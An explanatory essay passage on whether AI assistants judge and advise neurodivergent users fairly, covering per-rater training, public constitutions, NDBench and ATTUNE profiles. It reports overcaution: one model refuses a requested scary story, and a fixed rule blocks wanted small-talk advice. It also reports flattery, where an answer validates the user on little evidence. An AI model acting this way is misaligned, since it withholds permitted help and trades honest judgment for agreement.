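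Neurodivergence could predict ratings of tone better than age or gender, because differences in communication are part of what people mean by autism, but no published study seems to have tested this. One study found that weighting by autistic traits made no significant difference, but it was not a fair test because it involved nine people and used weights too similar to overturn a vote.

### Keeping each rater's judgement separate

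A developer doesn't have to decide in advance which groups matter if the training data keeps each person's ratings separate. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes three ways to train on such data, which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues introduced in 2022. The first trains a separate model for each rater and combines the predictions. The second trains a single model to predict all the raters' labels at once. The third uses a mostly shared model, which learns what the text means, and adds a separate final part for each rater, which learns how that person responds to it.

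Jury Learning (Gordon et al., 2022) describes a model that predicts a person's rating from the text, the person's identity and the groups they belong to. A developer explicitly chooses a "jury" of people whose predicted ratings to combine, and can easily change who is on it. Before deciding how to train the assistant, a developer could compare the predicted ratings of a mostly autistic jury and a mostly non-autistic one for the same answer.

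*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* reports that several studies have found that predicting individuals' labels works better than training on a majority vote. It also cites Kanclerz and colleagues, who improved predictions significantly using a few labels from each person on highly controversial texts. For assistants, developers would ask raters to compare pairs of responses that divide people, such as a warm and a plain version of the same advice. But the improvement may be smaller for preference ratings, since personal information barely helped Chen and colleagues predict the ratings in PRISM.

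Keeping each rater's ratings separate preserves the minority's signal, because a developer can pool them later but can't separate ratings that were pooled from the start. It also makes privacy harder to protect, since a model that predicts one rater's choices is in effect a profile of that person. Learning about a group takes a few ratings from each of many people, while learning about individuals takes more ratings from each person, so the two aims compete for the same budget.

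Even a very good model of 20 autistic raters describes only those 20 people. To serve a new autistic user, an assistant would still have to find out which of the raters, if any, that user resembles.

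## Can rubrics and personal settings correct what ratings miss?

A developer could leave the ratings as they are and correct the assistant with written principles, instructions that it reads during use, or settings for each user. The developer then wouldn't have to work out which raters a new user resembles.

These remedies affect different people. Suppose the colleague who received the email "This figure is wrong. Send the correct one" asks an assistant whether it was rude. However carefully the email's writer has set up their own assistant, those settings won't affect the answer, because it comes from the colleague's assistant.

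| Remedy | What it changes | Who has to act | Whom it can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles used in training | The default | The developer | Everyone, including people whose messages somebody else pastes in |
| Instructions at the time of use | One conversation or one product | The user, or the company running the product | People who know what to ask for, or whose provider does |
| Personal settings | One user's answers | The user | People who know their preferences and will state them |

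### The public's principle on disability

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants voted on short statements about how the AI should behave and could add their own. The researchers kept the statements with the broadest support and rewrote them as 75 principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." In training, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, so each principle works as a one-line rubric for an AI judge.

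Three similar statements from the public became a principle favouring the answer that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's own list of 58 principles at the time opposed discrimination but had no particular focus on accessibility.

The public also wanted the "most friendly" answer, and one that shows "a use of manners in every scenario". A judge applying either principle would probably pick the warmer reply to the panicking presenter, though one applying the public's call for clear and concise answers could pick the shorter reply. Huang and colleagues did not rank the principles and left the model to deal with conflicts. If the model used all 75 equally often in training, it would judge about one comparison in 75 by the disability principle and about four by the four principles that mention friendliness, courtesy or kindness.

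The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their list of principles. They tested both on BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes, often by asking questions the text doesn't answer. For example, a passage might mention a disabled and a non-disabled job applicant, followed by a question about which is less capable. The model trained on the public's list had lower bias scores in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. The scores appear only in a bar chart, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post about the project, calls the overall difference "clear but small".

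The disability principle may not have caused the drop in disability bias. The researchers changed the whole list of principles at once, and bias about physical appearance also fell especially far, although none of the public's principles mentions appearance. Anthropic thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same requests, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those requests. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

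BBQ also tests how a model reacts to a label. A model could stop assuming that a disabled applicant is less capable and still call a blunt email rude.

One exchange suggests how a general principle can override a specific request. When the researchers asked for "a very scary story about death", the model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one, and the model trained on the public's list declined. The public had voted for a principle favouring the "least scary" response. A principle requiring manners in every scenario could similarly keep someone who asks for a reply without pleasantries from getting one.

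The voting rule gave minorities some protection. The researchers sorted participants into opinion groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it, so any group that firmly rejected a statement could block it. But the software found only two groups, and neurodivergent people could easily have been split between them. Suppose 3% of each group are neurodivergent and all reject a principle on courtesy, while 95% of the others accept it. Agreement is then about 92% in each group, which gives a score of 0.85, above the cutoff of 0.72. If the same people had formed their own group, the score would have been zero.

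The researchers balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region, but not by disability. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The objection to pooled ratings therefore also applies to a public list of principles, although disabled people can at least read what the majority chose.

### Principles since then

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* says the company added a version of the disability principle to the constitution for the models it announced in March 2024, and credits the addition with reducing stereotype bias. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) reported in January that the company was moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list. Anthropic now treats a much longer document, rather than that list, as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave.

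OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between five and 20 requests and ranked four answers to each. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI chose the requests, so a disagreement about tone could appear only if one of them happened to prompt it.

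Participants in that exercise also explained their rankings, which matters more here than the 80% because reasons can help distinguish a taste from a medical view. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that pairs contested requests with rubrics drawn from the crowd, so other researchers can inspect why people preferred an answer. A rater who wrote "kind to a nervous reader" would be expressing a taste, while "doesn't sound like someone with no social skills" would be much closer to a medical view.

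Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreements. A developer could mark "don't insult the user" as settled and "open with sympathy" as contested. An AI judge could then ignore whether an answer opens with sympathy when scoring it, unless the user has asked for such an opening or asked to leave it out.

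The wording of a principle would matter a good deal. "Most understanding of people with disabilities" leaves the judge to decide what counts as understanding, and a judge could easily favor an answer that gently recommends more eye contact. A narrower criterion, which a judge can check against the text, would be that the answer doesn't call a message rude, cold or disordered merely because it is short or literal. But somebody has to write and test such a criterion for each convention, because some short messages really are rude.

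### Telling the assistant about the user

Training is slow and expensive, while an instruction takes effect immediately. In the study by Haroon and colleagues, adding two sentences changed most of GPT-4o's verdicts on literal speakers. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* introduces NDBench, which tests whether it is enough to tell an assistant who the user is.

The researchers asked two models, the chat version of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24 questions. Some questions asked for help with planning or for a technical explanation, some described distress, and some asked how to force oneself to be more normal. The models answered each question with no background, with a profile of a neurodivergent user, and with the profile plus four instructions. There were four profiles (ADHD, autism, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD), which made 576 answers.

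The instructions told the model to structure its answer, break tasks into small steps, briefly acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice, and not advise the user to mask. Two AI judges then scored every answer from 0 to 4 on how much it encouraged masking.

| Average masking score | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
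| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The instructions cut the score by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5, but the profile alone barely changed it. All the averages are low for a scale that runs to 4, partly because most of the questions gave the models little reason to mention masking.

The profile alone did change the wording. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to fewer than one in every two answers. The drop is less surprising given that each profile included the user's preferred way of communicating as well as a neurotype. But the models still advised neurodivergent users to act neurotypical about as often as before, which suggests that softened wording and this advice are separate problems, though critics of ratings tend to treat them together.

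The reduction in masking advice partly measures how well the models follow instructions, because the researchers told them not to recommend masking and then measured whether they still did. More than half of the original score remained in both models, so even a direct prohibition did not fully work.

The 192 answers without a profile also contain less information than their number suggests, because each model received the same 24 questions four times, at a setting meant to produce the same answer every time.

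In one example, a user says that their boss keeps telling them to "read the room" in meetings, and asks, "How do I force myself to act more normal?" Both models gave practical advice on behaving like neurotypical colleagues when they had no profile, but rejected the idea of acting normal when given the instructions. One model offered to turn the boss's vague hint into something the user could observe, which is probably more useful than advice to smile more. But it isn't quite what the user asked for, and a user whose job is at risk might want the original advice as well.

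No neurodivergent people rated the answers or helped design the instructions, and the researchers don't claim that users would prefer the instructed answers. Those answers were also about 22% longer, with two more headings each, and long answers had overwhelmed some of the autistic workers in the study by Jang and colleagues.

### What the AI judges could and couldn't score

The judges scored six qualities, and the researchers required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 before relying on a score. Masking and acknowledgment of the user's experience both met that threshold. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* reports alphas of 0.835 for masking and 0.735 for acknowledgment in its text, but 0.808 and 0.700 in its table. It also gives two sets of final masking scores. The second set, 0.29 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-5, would make both models' reductions in masking nearly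 50%. These discrepancies make the exact figures uncertain but don't change the direction of any result.

Pathologising, which means treating a neurotype as an illness, is the fault most central to a medical view, but the two judges agreed on it no better than chance (alpha = 0.01). NDBench therefore can't show whether a profile or an instruction makes it better or worse. Agreement was below zero on both stereotyping (−0.03) and talking down to the user.

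Alpha can be low even when judges rarely disagree. If two judges each flag three answers out of 100 and never flag the same one, they agree on 94 answers, but alpha is about −0.03. The researchers report that scores for these faults were close to zero throughout, and take this as evidence against the belief that assistants are broadly patronising towards neurodivergent users.

That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but it depends on the judges being able to recognise pathologising language. Both judges came from the same class of models as the ones under test, and may have missed the same problems. The small models that Rizvi and colleagues tested tended to accept "deficit" and "illness" as neutral words for autism. A judge that did the same would find very little pathologising anywhere. The researchers could have checked for this by mixing in some answers that people had written to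 be plainly pathologising and counting how many the judges caught.

Written principles have the same weakness. If a developer adds a criterion against pathologising and has an AI judge apply it, training will reward whatever the judge recognises as meeting that criterion.

### Profiles made of preferences

Users of the main assistants can already change the style of the answers they get. ChatGPT has custom instructions, which users write themselves, and Claude offers preset styles. In *ATTUNE*, Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues object that such features cover only one general quality at a time, such as a gentle tone, and include no safeguard against advice to mask. This criticism fits preset styles better than custom instructions, which can ask for several things at once. *ATTUNE* itself suggests that platforms could use custom instructions to hold the profiles it proposes.

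Their profile has seven scales, each running from 1 to 5: literalness, length, tolerance of metaphor, visual complexity, pace, how openly the assistant names emotions, and how far it avoids giving orders. A neutral score of 3 adds no instruction. A score of 4 or 5 for literalness adds an instruction to use direct, explicit language and avoid idioms. The scales allow 78,125 combinations, so two autistic users can have very different profiles. A fixed instruction for every user also forbids the assistant from advising eye contact, recommending small talk or presenting neurotypical behaviour as a goal.

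The researchers tested four versions of Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, on ten situations with each of four profiles, which gave 40 answers per version. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| | No profile | Profile | Profile and ban on masking advice | Both, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking terms, such as "small talk" | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient answers, out of 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
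| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.19 | 3.15 | 3.29 |
| Clarity | 3.05 | 3.35 | 3.27 | 3.52 |

The profile removed most of the masking terms, but there were only five. It also lowered the helpfulness score by about a point. Muniganti and colleagues argue that the score favours thorough answers, and that a dense answer can overload someone who asked for slow, simple ones. That may well be true, but their own examples make the drop hard to dismiss. When a user with a low score for visual complexity asked about workplace rights, the final version only named the Equality Act 2010 and said that one can ask for reasonable adjustments. The researchers accept that such answers can lose content, and suggest a short answer with further detail that the user can open.

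Another profile was for someone with pathological demand avoidance, a pattern of strong resistance to everyday demands. When asked how to handle a job interview, the assistant only asked which part felt most challenging. Most of the autistic workers in the earlier chatbot study disliked being questioned before they got any advice. A person who avoids demands might feel differently, but no autistic people helped design or test these profiles.

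The ban on masking advice is also the only part of the profile that users can't adjust. Someone who wants to practise small talk before an interview would have to go elsewhere. Many autistic people in the online communities wanted help with conventions like this, so the rule protects some users but removes a choice that others want.

The system also needs a way to obtain each user's profile. To build training data, the researchers inferred profiles from keywords in 903 Reddit posts. In a manual check of a sample, the inferred values were right half the time, compared with about 20% by guessing. The researchers propose that real users start with a questionnaire or guided conversation and then correct the resulting profile, which is sensible given how often the inferred values were wrong.

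### What a personal setting costs

Someone who fills in a profile like this has more or less told the company that they are disabled. Muniganti and colleagues recommend storing profiles only on the user's device, with consent and encryption. A simpler solution is to leave the diagnosis out. A request for "short answers, no idioms" reveals little, because many neurotypical people would ask for the same.

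Leaving out the diagnosis has another advantage, because a label stored in the settings could skew the advice on every request. In the advice audit, mentioning autism made the models much more likely to recommend turning down invitations. NDBench can't show whether the label itself helps, because its profiles always combined a neurotype with a list of preferences.

Labels also invite stereotypes that few users would challenge. In *NeuroBridge*, 12 neurotypical people talked to an AI character who was direct and literal, as many autistic people are, and most thought the portrayal accurate. They may have been right, since an advisory board of autistic people had helped shape the character, but they had little basis for judging. If a company sold an "autism mode" that was merely curt, its neurotypical staff might not notice the problem.

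People who like plain answers may still want softly worded emails, so even an accurate profile may cover only some of what they want from an assistant. All seven ATTUNE scales describe how the assistant should talk to the user. A useful setting would separate that from how the assistant writes on the user's behalf and how it judges messages from other people.

The assistant could instead learn each person's taste from their choices, using a reward model that scores answers for a particular user. In the worked example of warm and plain answers, only separate rewards suited both the majority and the minority. Users also wouldn't have to describe themselves, which some people with ADHD found difficult. But the model needs evidence to learn a person's taste, and personal information barely improved predictions of the PRISM ratings.

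Learning from a person's choices also risks teaching the assistant to flatter them, because people tend to choose answers that validate them and a personal reward model has no other raters to offset this. One of the instructed answers about reading the room told the user, "That's a them problem, not a you problem." This may be comforting and even true, but the model's only information about the boss was one remark, which could have been a clumsy request to stop interrupting. The AI judges scored the instructed answers much higher for acknowledging the user's experience, with GPT-5's average rising from 1.70 to 3.31 out of 4, but they did not check whether the comfort was deserved.

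A developer could reduce the risk by personalising only the form of an answer, such as its length, literalness and layout, while applying the same standard to facts and judgements for every user. Form can still affect content, as when the setting for very short answers removed facts from the answer about workplace rights. But this approach would at least stop a preference for directness from turning into a preference for agreement.

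### People who never change the settings

Personal settings and typed instructions help users who know what they want, but they don't change the default. They do little for someone who has no diagnosis, who thinks the problem is how they ask, or who has never opened the settings menu. OpenAI calls a model's defaults "powerful" and says future work could define several defaults for different outlooks.

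A company can change its own product's default without retraining by adding an instruction to the start of every conversation. NDBench suggests that this instruction would have to spell out what the assistant should not do. It would also apply to neurotypical users, so it couldn't assume that everyone wants the same style. It could say "Don't treat a short or literal message as a sign that something is wrong with the writer," which would suit nearly everybody, but not "Never use softened wording."

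An assistant's default behavior matters most to people who are not its users. A job applicant can't attach a communication profile to a covering letter and expect the employer's assistant to apply it. The employer could add an instruction but has no particular reason to think of it. The applicant's only dependable protection is an assistant that judges plain writing fairly without being told to.
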